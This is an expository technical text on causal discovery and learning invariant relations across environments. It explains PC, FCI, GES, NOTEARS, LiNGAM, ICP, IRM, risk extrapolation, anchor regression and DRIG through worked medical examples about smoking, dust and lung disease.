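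Faithfulness fails when causal effects cancel out. In an example from Robins and colleagues, X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes, Y is a later measure of disease and Z is an unmeasured common cause. With all three standardised, the equations are X = aZ + noise and Y = bX + cZ + noise, so the covariance of X and Y is b + ac. If b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, the covariance is 0.72 − 0.72 = 0. Anyone who assumed faithfulness would then wrongly conclude that smoking does not cause the disease, when it has a large harmful effect.

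The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation, b = −ac, has zero probability of happening by chance if a, b and c are drawn from a continuous distribution. Robins and colleagues add that statisticians already rely on faithfulness when they drop a variable from a causal study because its regression coefficient is small. But some cancellations are deliberate. A doctor who adjusts each patient's dose until blood pressure is normal may remove most of the correlation between the dose and the pressure.

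Faithfulness also excludes most mathematically possible patterns of independence. Distributions over four variables can show 18,300 such patterns, as Robins and colleagues report, and directed acyclic graphs can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000 of them.

### The PC algorithm on four variables

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses independence tests to infer an equivalence class of causal graphs. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) demonstrates it on a graph with the same shape as the following example. Suppose a clinic records smoking, dust at work, lung disease and cough, and the true graph is smoking → lung disease ← dust, with a further arrow from lung disease to cough.

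1. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, which takes six lines without arrowheads.
2. It tests each pair for independence. Smokers are no more likely than others to work in dust, so it deletes the line between smoking and dust.
3. It tests each pair that is still linked while holding one neighbouring variable fixed. Among people with the same disease status, coughing is unrelated to smoking and to dust, so two more lines go.
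4. It repeats the tests with larger sets of neighbours held fixed. In this example it finds no further independence, and three lines remain.
5. It looks for v-structures. Smoking and dust both have a line to lung disease but none to each other, and they are independent when the disease is not held fixed. A chain or a fork through the disease would have made them dependent, so both arrows must point towards it.
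6. It works out which other arrows follow. An arrow from cough to lung disease would create another v-structure and make dust and cough independent, which they are not. The last arrow therefore runs from lung disease to cough.

The algorithm has found the right graph out of the 543 directed acyclic graphs on four variables. It has identified smoking and dust as the parents of the disease and cough as an effect, without using any medical knowledge. Glymour and colleagues state more generally that PC converges to the true equivalence class as the sample grows if the records are independent draws from one distribution, there is no hidden confounding, and the Markov and faithfulness assumptions hold.

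The class may be far less informative than in this example. The clinic's earlier graph, poverty → smoking → lung disease → cough with the further arrow poverty → lung disease, has no v-structure, so PC would find the four correct lines but could not put an arrowhead on any of them. The class contains eight graphs, which give lung disease five different sets of parents: smoking alone, poverty alone, both, cough alone, or no parents.

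A little background knowledge would resolve most of this. If the analyst specifies that poverty and smoking come before the disease, the arrow from disease to cough follows by step 6. Only the direction between poverty and smoking remains undetermined, and it does not affect which variables are the disease's parents. *Optimizing Data-driven Causal Discovery Using Knowledge-guided Search* (2023) develops a search that uses prior knowledge in this way.

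PC is fast when each variable has few neighbours. Glymour and colleagues say it can handle tens of thousands of variables or more when the graph is sparse and the distributions are simple. But each step builds on the ones before it, and the tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that one incorrect independence test can affect the entire graph. In the original version, the result could also depend on the order of the tests, because each edge deletion changed which tests came next. PC-stable, a variant described in *Causal discovery in high-dimensional, multicollinear datasets*, removes this dependence by making all the deletions for a given size of conditioning set at once.

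### Allowing for hidden confounding

PC can return the wrong graph if the data omit a common cause of two variables. The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI) keeps the independence tests but no longer assumes that every link is an arrow in one direction or the other. It marks the end of a link with a circle when that end could be an arrowhead or a tail, and it draws a double-headed arrow between two variables that must share a hidden cause.

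Suppose that unrecorded poverty raises the risk of both lung disease and heart disease. Dust also causes lung disease, and a family history of heart trouble also causes heart disease. The four recorded variables give FCI the following output, which has the same form as an example in Glymour and colleagues' review:

dust o→ lung disease ↔ heart disease ←o family history

Dust is correlated with lung disease, and lung disease with heart disease, but dust and heart disease are independent. Lung disease must therefore be a collider, so it does not cause heart disease. Family history is correlated with heart disease but independent of lung disease, so by the same reasoning heart disease does not cause lung disease. Since the two diseases are correlated but neither causes the other, they must have a hidden common cause.

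Without the assumption, FCI establishes less than PC does in the same example. It can still establish that lung disease causes cough and that no hidden factor confounds the two, since otherwise smoking and cough would not be independent given the disease. But the other two links become smoking o→ lung disease ←o dust, which means that smoking, for example, may cause the disease or may only share an unrecorded cause with it. The worst-case theorem is about the arrows into the target, lung disease, and the only arrow that FCI fully determines leads out of it.

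### Searching for the graph with the best score

Score-based methods score each graph by how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity, and search for the graph with the best score. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which can be written as the log-likelihood minus ½ ln n for every parameter, where n is the sample size. With 1,000 patients, an additional parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 3.45 to improve the score.

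Scores of this kind do not distinguish between Markov-equivalent graphs. With yes-or-no variables, the chain and the fork each need five probabilities and fit any dataset equally well, so their BIC is the same. *Greedy equivalence search* (GES) therefore moves from one equivalence class to another. It starts with no arrows, repeatedly makes the addition that improves the score most, and then removes arrows as long as doing so improves the score. The score is a sum with one term per variable, as *Optimizing Data-driven Causal Discovery* explains, so changing one variable's parents alters only one term.

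In large samples, GES and PC converge to the same equivalence class under nearly the same assumptions, but their results can differ on small samples. GES also requires a parametric model, such as linear equations with normal noise, as *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) notes. When Glymour and colleagues wrote their 2019 review, GES had no counterpart that allowed for unknown confounders, although a hybrid called GFCI used GES to propose links and FCI to prune and orient them.

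Search is necessary because there are too many graphs to score every one. There are 543 directed acyclic graphs on four variables, 29,281 on five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ on ten. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018) point out in *DAGs with NO TEARS* that finding the best graph is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. At the time, exact methods could handle only a few dozen variables. The paper's method, NOTEARS, turns the search into a continuous optimisation problem instead of stepping from graph to graph.

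NOTEARS fits a table of weights W, in which entry (i, j) is the coefficient of variable i in the equation for variable j. Given n records of d variables in a data matrix X, it minimises

(1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁  subject to  h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. In the constraint, W∘W is the table with every entry squared, and the trace of its exponential adds up all the loops in the graph, giving longer loops less weight, so h is zero only if there are no loops. For two variables with weight 1 in one direction and b in the other, h equals 2 cosh(b) − 2, which is about 1.09 at b = 1, about 0.01 at b = 0.1 and zero at b = 0. Because h changes smoothly, a standard optimiser can follow its slope, and Zheng and colleagues implemented the method in about 50 lines of code. The optimiser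 is guaranteed only to find a *stationary point*, where small changes bring no improvement, but in their tests the scores came close to the best possible.

Zheng and colleagues cite proofs that minimizing the squared error recovers a true graph without assuming faithfulness. A calculation with two variables shows that this must depend on the size of the noise. Let Z again be exposure to smoke, with variance 1, and let lung damage be Y = 2Z + e, with var(e) = 4.01. Leaving the penalty aside, the correct graph Z → Y leaves a total unexplained variance of 1 + 4.01 = 5.01. The reversed graph leaves 8.01 + 0.50 = 8.51, so the method finds the right direction. If damage is instead recorded in units ten times as large, the correct graph leaves 1.04 and the reversed graph 0.58, so the method picks the wrong direction even though the causal relationship is the same. If all the noise terms have the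 same variance, the correct graph always leaves less unexplained variance, so a simulation with equal noise is an easy test for the method.

### Direction from the shape of the noise

Other methods distinguish between equivalent graphs by restricting the form of the equations. The *linear non-Gaussian acyclic model* (LiNGAM) assumes linear equations and noise that does not follow a normal distribution.

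Suppose Y = X + ε, where X and ε are independent and each is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Regressing Y on X leaves the residual ε, which has the same spread at every value of X. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of ½ and the residual (X − ε)/2. This residual must be zero when Y = 2, because X and ε both equal 1, but it can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 when Y = 0. It is therefore dependent on Y, though uncorrelated with it, which shows that the regression runs against the causal direction.

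The clue disappears if X and ε are both normal, because the residuals are then independent of the predictor in either direction. If at most one of them is normal, the direction is identifiable. For many variables, the original algorithm uses independent component analysis to separate mixed signals into independent sources, then reorders the sources so that each variable depends only on earlier ones. Glymour and colleagues argue that exact normality should be rare in linear systems, because a sum of independent terms is normal only if every term is. They concede that the direction is harder to detect the closer the noise is to normal, and that whether real noise is far enough from normal remains a practical question.

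*Additive noise models* allow nonlinear relationships by making each variable an arbitrary function of its parents plus independent noise, Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ) + εᵢ. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) proves that under mild conditions the data determine the whole graph, not just its equivalence class. *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2009) proves a similar result for discrete variables, showing that a model that fits in one direction almost never fits in reverse. The post-nonlinear model, Y = f₂(f₁(X) + ε), extends this approach to allow for distortion in measurement. Glymour and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, its causal direction is undetermined in only five special cases.

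The asymmetry depends on restricting the equations. If f can be any function of the cause and the noise, one can find an independent noise term in both directions. If the true process lies outside the chosen family, the result can be misleading. Rounding a continuous measurement into a few categories, as the clinic does when it records "ill" or "healthy", can also destroy the evidence. Even within additive noise models, *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) finds the general case difficult in practice and turns to a narrower one, in which the effects of the parents add up.

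Hidden confounding is a problem here too, because if a cause and its effect are both affected by an unmeasured variable, the regression residual need not be independent of the cause. *LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2026) lists two LiNGAM variants, ParceLiNGAM and RCD, that detect pairs of variables with a hidden common cause and leave part of the graph undirected.

### How many records are enough

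All these guarantees assume unlimited data. With a finite sample, a near-cancellation is as damaging as an exact one. If c in the smoking example changes from −0.8 to −0.78, the correlation between cigarettes and disease becomes 0.72 − 0.702 = 0.018. The distribution is now faithful. But the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n, so the clinic would need more than 12,000 patients for 0.018 to be two standard errors from zero. With 1,000 patients, a test would probably find no link between smoking and disease.

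Uhler and colleagues measured how common such near-violations are. They generated 10,000 random graphs for each setting, drew the strength of each arrow uniformly from −1 to 1, and found the weakest nonzero partial correlation in each graph. A *partial correlation* is the correlation that remains between two variables after adjusting for others. The right-hand column of the table gives their results for ten variables with an average of two neighbours each. The middle column gives the sample size at which two standard errors equal the threshold.

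| Threshold | Records needed | Graphs with a non-zero partial correlation below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | about 90 per cent |
| 0.001 | 4,000,000 | about 70 per cent |

The proportion is higher for larger graphs. For a *tree*, a graph with only one route between any two variables, Uhler and colleagues prove that it is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1), where λ is the threshold and p the number of variables. With 100 variables and a threshold of 0.01, the proportion is at least 63 per cent.

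These proportions depend on the distribution from which the researchers drew the arrows' strengths. More weak arrows would raise the proportions, and fewer would lower them. PC does not use every partial correlation, but counting only those between directly linked variables barely reduced the proportions. When Uhler and colleagues excluded weak arrows altogether, the results improved a great deal for trees. They hardly improved for graphs with many routes between the same variables, because strong effects can cancel as easily as weak ones. Causal systems in medicine, where poverty affects health by many routes, probably look more like these graphs than like trees.

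Robins and colleagues prove a more general limit. A procedure is *pointwise consistent* if, for any fixed truth, the probability of a wrong answer goes to zero as records accumulate. It is *uniformly consistent* if a single sample size can make that probability small for every possible truth with an effect above a given size. They show that, under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, procedures for detecting a causal effect can be pointwise consistent but not uniformly consistent when there may be hidden confounders, even if the time order of the variables is known. For every sample size n, there are two distributions with different causal effects that n records cannot distinguish. The proof covers independence tests, scores and Bayesian methods.

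An analyst with a million records therefore cannot calculate how likely the discovered arrow is to be wrong without knowing how close the true model is to a cancellation. There are also no valid confidence intervals that narrow around the true effect, so this epistemic uncertainty has no reliable measure. Randomised experiments avoid this problem because randomisation removes the arrows from any confounder to the treatment.

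Zhang and Spirtes (2012) report in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* that ruling out hidden confounding does not help either if the time order is unknown. Spirtes and Zhang (2014) add in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* that the impossibility extends to estimating the equivalence class.

Zhang and Spirtes restore uniform consistency with a stronger assumption, *strong faithfulness*, which requires every partial correlation that the graph does not force to zero to exceed some fixed λ. But strong faithfulness failed in most of Uhler and colleagues' random graphs. Zhang and Spirtes also consider a weaker condition, that small partial correlations indicate small direct effects. This is more plausible, but a uniformly consistent procedure based on it must return "no conclusion" more often.

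Discovery can still be useful with samples far smaller than these results suggest are needed. Glymour and colleagues describe a search for genes that influence when thale cress flowers, which used measurements of 21,326 genes in only 47 plant samples. The researchers ran PC on 100 random halves of the data and, for each half, calculated each gene's smallest possible effect across the graphs in the resulting class. They then ranked the genes by how often their effects were among the largest. Five of the top 25 were already known to affect flowering. The researchers tested nine others for which viable mutants were available, and four of these also affected it. The ranking could be useful as long as it placed promising genes near the top, even if the graph was wrong. To show how much the causal analysis contributed, it would have to be compared with a ranking by simple correlation.

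### Assumed and discovered structure compared

Economists, psychologists, sociologists and biologists fitted linear causal models long before causal discovery algorithms existed. *Causal discovery of linear acyclic models with arbitrary distributions* (2012) notes that they mostly took the structure as known or compared a few alternatives. Discovery algorithms replace these assumptions about particular arrows with general assumptions about noise, faithfulness and confounding.

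| | Assumed structure | Discovered structure |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Knowledge of how the data arise | Many records of all the variables, plus any background knowledge |
| Assumptions | Each arrow, each missing arrow and the absence or location of hidden causes | The Markov assumption, with faithfulness (PC, FCI, GES) or a restricted form of equation and noise (LiNGAM, additive noise models, NOTEARS); no hidden confounding, except in FCI and some variants of LiNGAM |
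| What could refute it | A dependence where the graph implies independence; an experiment | A pattern of independences that no graph produces; residuals that depend on the supposed cause in both directions; an experiment |
| Doubt with unlimited data | Whether the truth is another graph that implies the same independences | Directions within the equivalence class; whether the general assumptions hold |

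The assumptions behind a drawn graph are easier to criticise one at a time than those behind causal discovery. A lung specialist can judge whether coughing damages the lungs, but no specialist can judge directly whether the effects of poverty, smoking and dust happen to cancel out in one city, or whether the noise in a cough score is additive. However, a drawn graph may need too many assumptions. Thirty variables form 435 pairs, and *Toward a causal model of chronic back pain* argues that a graph of every potential cause of chronic back pain would be too complicated to have much practical value. It proposes using discovery to prune the graph.

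A mistake in a graph drawn by a researcher can stay confined to one arrow, but a mistake by the PC algorithm can spread to others. PC assumes there are no hidden common causes, so when two variables share one, it can produce a false link between them and may then use that link to orient other links.

Someone who has drawn a causal graph from medical knowledge can test it against the independences in the data. But the PC algorithm builds its graph from those independences, so their agreement with the graph is no further evidence for it. New evidence has to come from an experiment or from a population whose data the algorithm has not used.

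Even unlimited records from one population would not let PC distinguish the chain from the fork, or rule out a reversed arrow in a drawn graph. LiNGAM could determine the direction, but only under the assumption that the relations are linear and the noise is not normal. Neither method can learn from such records which mechanisms will change elsewhere. The clinic could discover the arrow from lung disease to cough in its city data without learning that villagers might also cough because of colds. An analyst who draws a selection diagram can mark cough as unstable from general knowledge, whereas an algorithm needs data in which the mechanism has already changed. Invariant causal prediction uses such data, searching several environments for sets of features whose relation to the target stays the same.

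## Theory: learning stable relations from several environments

We cannot tell from the city clinic's records whether smoking causes lung disease or lung disease makes people smoke, but records from a second town can help. In the city, 60 per cent of smokers and one in fifteen non-smokers were ill. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people in the town smoke, and that 240 of the smokers and 40 of the non-smokers are ill. The risks are the same as in the city, but smokers make up 86 per cent of the ill, compared with 75 per cent in the city, and 22 per cent of the healthy, compared with 12.5 per cent. If smoking causes the disease, the higher share of smokers in the town is enough to explain these differences. If the disease caused smoking, the frequency of the disease and the smoking rates among the ill and the healthy would all have to differ between the two places by exactly the amounts that keep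 both risks the same.

This reasoning relies on *autonomy*, the assumption that an intervention on one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Hidden Variables* (Christiansen, 2020) expresses this by writing the joint distribution as a product of factors P(variable | its parents), one per variable. An intervention on a variable changes only that variable's factor. In the town, only the factor P(smoking) has changed.

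### Choosing the environments

Researchers often discard this kind of evidence. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the NIST handwritten digits, which came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the popular version, shuffled the data so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures of writers. This brought the two distributions closer together but destroyed the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

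Dividing a dataset into environments after it has been collected can go wrong in two ways. A random division produces groups with the same distribution, which are no more informative than one group. A division by the wrong variable makes the relation that the analyst wants to find differ between environments. Suppose the city clinic's coughing patients form one environment and its other patients form another. Among smokers, 120 of the 130 who cough are ill (92 per cent), compared with 30 of the 120 who do not cough (25 per cent). The risk for smokers therefore appears to differ between the environments, although smoking has the same effect on everybody.

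Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, give a rule for avoiding this. If there is no hidden confounding, analysts may split records into environments by any variable known not to be an effect of the target, for example because it comes earlier in time. If the target is lung disease, year of birth qualifies, but a cough does not because the disease can cause it. The hospital may not qualify either, since people may travel to a specialist chest hospital because they have lung disease. The environments must also leave the target's own mechanism unchanged, which rules out comparing a hospital that has a new treatment with one that lacks it. Both conditions are causal assumptions that the analyst has to make before running any algorithm.

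### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the method that Peters and his co-authors introduced, uses such environments to search for the target's causal parents. It assumes that some set of features has the same relation to the target everywhere:

Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉb + εᵉ

where b is zero for features outside the set, and the noise εᵉ is independent of the features in the set and has the same distribution in every environment e. The parents form such a set if no environment intervenes on the target and no hidden variable confounds it with its parents. The analyst need not know which other variables the environments have changed. The method has three steps:

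1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, test whether a regression of the target on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Report the features that belong to all of them.

Suppose the clinic starts to record dust at work, which accounts for part of the noise in the earlier example of lung damage. The damage is now Y = 2·smoke + dust + e, where dust has variance 1 and e has variance 3.01. The cough score is cY + u as before. In the village, average exposures to smoke and dust are each one unit higher than in the city, and a cold has reduced c from 0.5 to 0.

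The three features have eight subsets. With no features, average damage is 3 units higher in the village, so the empty set fails. Regressing on smoke alone leaves the village residuals 1 unit higher because of the dust, and regressing on dust alone leaves them 2 units higher, so both of these sets fail. Every set with the cough score also fails, because the score helps predict damage in the city but not in the village. Only {smoke, dust} passes, and these are the true parents.

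The answer depends on how the two places differ. The table assumes enough records to reject every false hypothesis.

| What differs between city and village | Subsets that pass | ICP reports |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke, dust and coughing | {smoke, dust} | smoke, dust |
| Smoke and dust | {smoke, dust}, {smoke, dust, cough} | smoke, dust |
| Smoke and coughing | {smoke}, {smoke, dust} | smoke |
| Coughing | the empty set, {smoke}, {dust}, {smoke, dust} | nothing |
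| Nothing | all eight | nothing |
| The effect of smoke on damage | none | nothing |

An empty answer can therefore mean that the environments are too similar or that the assumptions are wrong. The analyst can tell which by looking at the list of passing subsets. If every subset passes, the environments are uninformative, but if none does, something has changed the target's own mechanism or the model is wrong in some other way.

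Small samples can produce empty answers too. With ten patients from each place, the difference of 1 unit after the regression on smoke is about 1.1 standard errors, and the difference of 2 units after the regression on dust is about 1.7. Both {smoke} and {dust} could easily pass the tests, and they have no feature in common. Effects that cancel can also produce an empty answer, with any amount of data. Peters and his co-authors construct a target with two causes, the second of which equals the negative of the first plus noise. Neither cause is changed in the first environment, the first cause is set to zero in the second, and the second cause is set to zero in the third. If the noise terms of the two causes have the same distribution, the target has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty set passes even though both causes have been intervened on.

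ICP guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every feature it reports is a true parent, where α is the significance level of the tests. A false feature can survive step 3 only if the test has rejected the true set of parents, which happens with probability at most α. This bound holds however many other subsets are tested, and the proof does not assume faithfulness. The union of the confidence intervals from all passing subsets also contains the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α. More records need not narrow these intervals, which stay wide when several subsets still pass in the available environments.

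Peters and colleagues tested the guarantee on 100 simulated linear systems, with 1,000 datasets from each. At α = 5 per cent, ICP kept its rate of false selections to 5 per cent, while every other method's rate reached 40 per cent or more. But LiNGAM was the best method for finding exactly the right set in 54 of the systems, and ICP was the best in only 23.

The number of environments ICP needs depends on what they change. In linear systems with normal noise, a separate intervention on each feature is enough to identify all the parents. A single intervention can be enough if it affects a parent that every other parent influences directly. An intervention on an effect of the target, such as the cold, can only show that the effect is not a parent. Computing time also limits ICP, because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature and exceeds a billion for 30 features. Analysts can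 reduce the computing time by screening the features first or limiting subset size.

An accepted set can predict better than the parents alone. In the second row of the table, coughing is the same in both places, so {smoke, dust, cough} passes. A predictor using all three features would have a mean squared error of 2.26, compared with 3.01 for one using only the parents. ICP leaves out the cough score because its purpose is to find causes.

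### Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation

ICP needs features that could plausibly be causes, which individual pixels are not. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, model an image as generated by two sets of hidden factors. The core factors, such as an animal's shape, determine the label. The non-core factors, such as the background, do not, but they are correlated with the core factors in ways that vary across domains. A predictor is optimal in a new domain if its output does not depend on the non-core factors, its training loss is as low as possible, and all the core factors that occur in that domain also occurred in training. The two sets of factors are difficult to separate because neither has been measured.

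Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and his co-authors proposed for this purpose, learns a representation Φ, a function that turns the raw input into new features. It looks for a Φ on which one and the same classifier w is optimal in every training environment:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w being a minimiser of Rᵉ(·∘Φ) for every e

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. Because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own, the problem is hard to solve, and the practical version replaces the constraints with a penalty:

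minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·(slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²] over Φ

Φ is now the whole predictor, and w is a number that multiplies its output. If scaling the predictions slightly up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the slope of the loss with respect to w is not zero there and the penalty is positive. For squared error this slope is −2E[(Y − Φ)Φ], so the penalty is zero when the residuals are uncorrelated with the predictions in every environment. λ sets the balance between accuracy and invariance.

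IRM requires less invariance than ICP does. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = Y + further noise of variance 1. The noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. ICP rejects even the true parent X₁, because the residual variance doubles. IRM accepts it, because the best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in both environments. When the regression includes both features, the best coefficient on X₂ changes from 10/11 to 20/21.

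*Risk extrapolation*, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares the losses themselves. Its objective is the average loss over the environments plus a multiple β of their variance:

minimise (1/m) Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + β·Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ) over f

In the original two-feature example, with one clinic at c = 0 and another at c = 0.5, the causal rule 2·X₁ has an error of 4.01 in both, so its variance term is zero. The least-squares rule from the training population has errors of 5.24 and 2.78, which also average 4.01 but have a variance of about 1.5. Risk extrapolation therefore ranks the causal rule higher for any positive β. But if the noise differs between environments, it can rank the wrong rule higher. In the example with variances of 10 and 20, the causal predictor X₁ has errors of 10 and 20, whereas 0.07·X₁ + 0.93·X₂ has errors of 0.91 and 0.96. Risk extrapolation ranks the second rule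 higher at every β, even though that rule depends almost entirely on an effect of the target.

### When IRM fails

IRM can choose a non-causal rule when it has too few environments. In each of the same two clinics, with c = 0 and c = 0.5, the rule 1.389·X1 + 0.613·X2 has residuals that are uncorrelated with its predictions, so its penalty is zero. IRM ranks it above the causal rule because its average error is slightly lower, at 4.005 against 4.01. At c = −0.5, the non-causal rule's error is 9.2. A third clinic with any other value of c would make its penalty nonzero, because the slope is a quadratic function of c and can be zero at no more than two values unless the weight on X2 is zero.

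That count agrees with a theorem of Arjovsky and his co-authors. The theorem covers linear relations, an input with d dimensions and a representation of rank r, which keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. Under these conditions, invariance across d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments implies invariance across all environments. For d = 2 and r = 1, the formula gives three. For 1,000 dimensions and rank 10, it gives 1,090, more hospitals than any study is likely to have. Arjovsky and his co-authors call the theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a counterpart for nonlinear relations.

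Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharp threshold in the number of training environments IRM needs for classification. In their model, a label of +1 or −1 generates two groups of normally distributed features. The *invariant* features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the mean and variance of the *environmental* features differ between environments. The learner observes a mixture of both groups, with unlimited data from each environment. If the mixture is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more training environments than environmental features. When there are not, its solution relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training loss than the best invariant one.

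An example with two unstable symptoms shows why. Each symptom is a score with noise of variance 1. In clinic A, the first averages 1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones, and the second averages 3 and −3. In clinic B, these averages are swapped. Each symptom's relation to the illness changes between clinics, but their sum averages 4 in ill patients and −4 in healthy ones in both, with the same variance. A rule based on the sum is right for 99.8 per cent of patients in both clinics. IRM and risk extrapolation do not penalise this rule, because the best classifier and the loss are the same in both. In a third clinic, where both symptoms average −1 in ill patients and 1 in healthy ones, the rule is right for only 8 per cent. More unstable features allow more such coincidences, and each additional environment removes one. Rosenfeld and his co-authors expect complex data such as images to have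 far more environmental features than there are environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for nonlinear mixtures is worse for IRM. They construct a predictor that is almost identical to the best invariant one on the training data and almost optimal under IRM's penalised objective. In an environment whose averages are sufficiently different, it makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly all examples. If the unstable associations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem shows that a good score on the objective is no evidence of robustness far from the training environments, though it does not establish that training would find this predictor. They derive similar results for risk extrapolation and other alternatives to IRM.

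*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting in which several predictors are invariant and IRM selects one that generalises worse. It also points out that a predictor invariant in the full populations may not be invariant in finite samples from them, so enforcing invariance strictly can exclude the right predictor.

### Anchor regression

ICP, IRM and risk extrapolation all aim for a relation that survives any change in the features. *Anchor regression*, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, aims for protection against shifts of limited size. An *anchor* is an observed variable that affects the system from outside, such as the label of the environment. Let r = Y − Xb be the residual and let r_A be the part of it that a linear regression on the anchor explains. If the anchor is an environment label, r_A is the average residual in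 each environment. As Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, set out, anchor regression chooses the coefficients b that minimise

E[(r − r_A)²] + γ·E[r_A²]

The two parts of the residual are uncorrelated, so the objective can also be written as E[r²] + (γ − 1)·E[r_A²], the ordinary squared error plus a penalty on the part of the residual that the environment explains. At γ = 1 the penalty disappears and the method is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. As γ grows, the solution approaches one whose average residual is zero in every environment, if such a solution exists.

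In the two-feature example with c fixed at 0.5, suppose a cold raises every cough score by 1 in one training clinic, while scores in the other are 1 below normal. If the weight on X2 is b₂, the environment explains b₂² of the squared error. Minimising the objective gives b₂ = 4.01 / (6.525 + 2γ), with a weight of 2 − b₂ on X1. The table shows the mean squared error of the resulting rules when the shift in cough scores has a mean square of 0, 1 (as in training), 5 or 25.

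| γ | Rule | No shift | 1 | 5 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53·X1 + 0.47·X2 | 2.85 | 3.07 | 3.95 | 8.38 |
| 5 | 1.76·X1 + 0.24·X2 | 3.23 | 3.29 | 3.52 | 4.70 |
| 25 | 1.93·X1 + 0.07·X2 | 3.74 | 3.75 | 3.77 | 3.87 |
| Unlimited | 2·X1 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.01 |

Each γ gives the lowest error in the column with the same number, as the method's guarantee implies. In a linear system, anchor regression minimises the worst-case error over shifts that point in directions in which the anchor already moves the system and whose mean square is at most γ times that of the training shifts. Yang et al. write this condition as E[δδᵀ] ⪯ γ·E[(MA)(MA)ᵀ], where δ is the new shift and MA is the effect of the anchor A in training. The shift δ must also be independent of the noise. The causal rule is best only when the shift can be unlimited. The rule for γ = 5 remains more accurate than the causal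 rule until the shift's mean square reaches about 13.

The guarantee covers only shifts in directions in which the training environments differ. If both clinics had the same average cough score, the weight on X2 would stay at 0.615 for every γ. The guarantee also covers only shifts that add to a variable. If c itself fell to −0.5, the rule for γ = 5 would have an error of 5.4, against 4.01 for the causal rule and 9.2 for least squares.

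Unlike ICP, anchor regression allows the environment to affect the target or a hidden confounder. Suppose the two clinics have equal levels of coughing from causes other than lung damage, but air pollution raises the damage by 1 in one clinic and lowers it by 1 in the other. ICP rejects every subset, while anchor regression with γ = 9 gives 0.82·X1 + 1.18·X2. In the earlier example of a town where pollution adds 3 to everyone's damage, this rule has an error of 5.3, compared with 13.0 for the causal rule and 7.1 for least squares. A larger γ moves the rule further from the causal one in this case, because coughing is evidence of the damage from pollution. Anchor regression therefore finds the causal coefficients only under extra conditions, and stable average errors do not prove that it has found them.

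### DRIG

Environments can differ in a variable's variance as well as its mean. The cold might make some villagers cough more and others less, so that the noise in the cough score has a variance of 4.26 instead of 2.26 but the same mean. Average residuals are then equal in both clinics, so anchor regression with an environment label has nothing to penalise, and the weight on X2 is 0.47 for every γ.

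*Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients* (DRIG), which Shen and colleagues published in 2026, uses both kinds of difference. It treats one environment, usually one without interventions, as the reference and minimises

R₀(b) + γ·Σₑ ωₑ(Rₑ(b) − R₀(b))

where R₀ is the squared error in the reference environment, Rₑ the error in environment e, and the weights ωₑ add up to one. At γ = 0 this is least squares on the reference environment alone, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. In the example, with a weight of ½ for each clinic, the village's excess error is 2b₂², so DRIG adds γb₂² to the reference error. That is exactly the penalty in the anchor regression example, so DRIG arrives at the rules in the table above.

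Its guarantee has the same form. For linear systems, the objective equals the worst-case error over all interventions whose second moments do not exceed S₀ + γ·Σₑ ωₑ(Sₑ − S₀), where Sₑ is the matrix of second moments of the noise in environment e. This requires the structural coefficients to be the same in every environment, and the noise in each environment to be at least as large in every direction as in the reference environment.

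With γ above 1, DRIG extrapolates beyond the training environments, which simpler robust training does not do. Arjovsky and his co-authors prove that, under regularity conditions, minimising the largest error over the training environments amounts to minimising a weighted average of their errors with non-negative weights. With γ = 5, DRIG gives the village a weight of 2.5 and the city a weight of −1.5. The negative weight lets DRIG extrapolate from the difference between city and village to a place where the cold is worse. If that difference is partly due to chance in small samples, a large γ magnifies the chance variation too.

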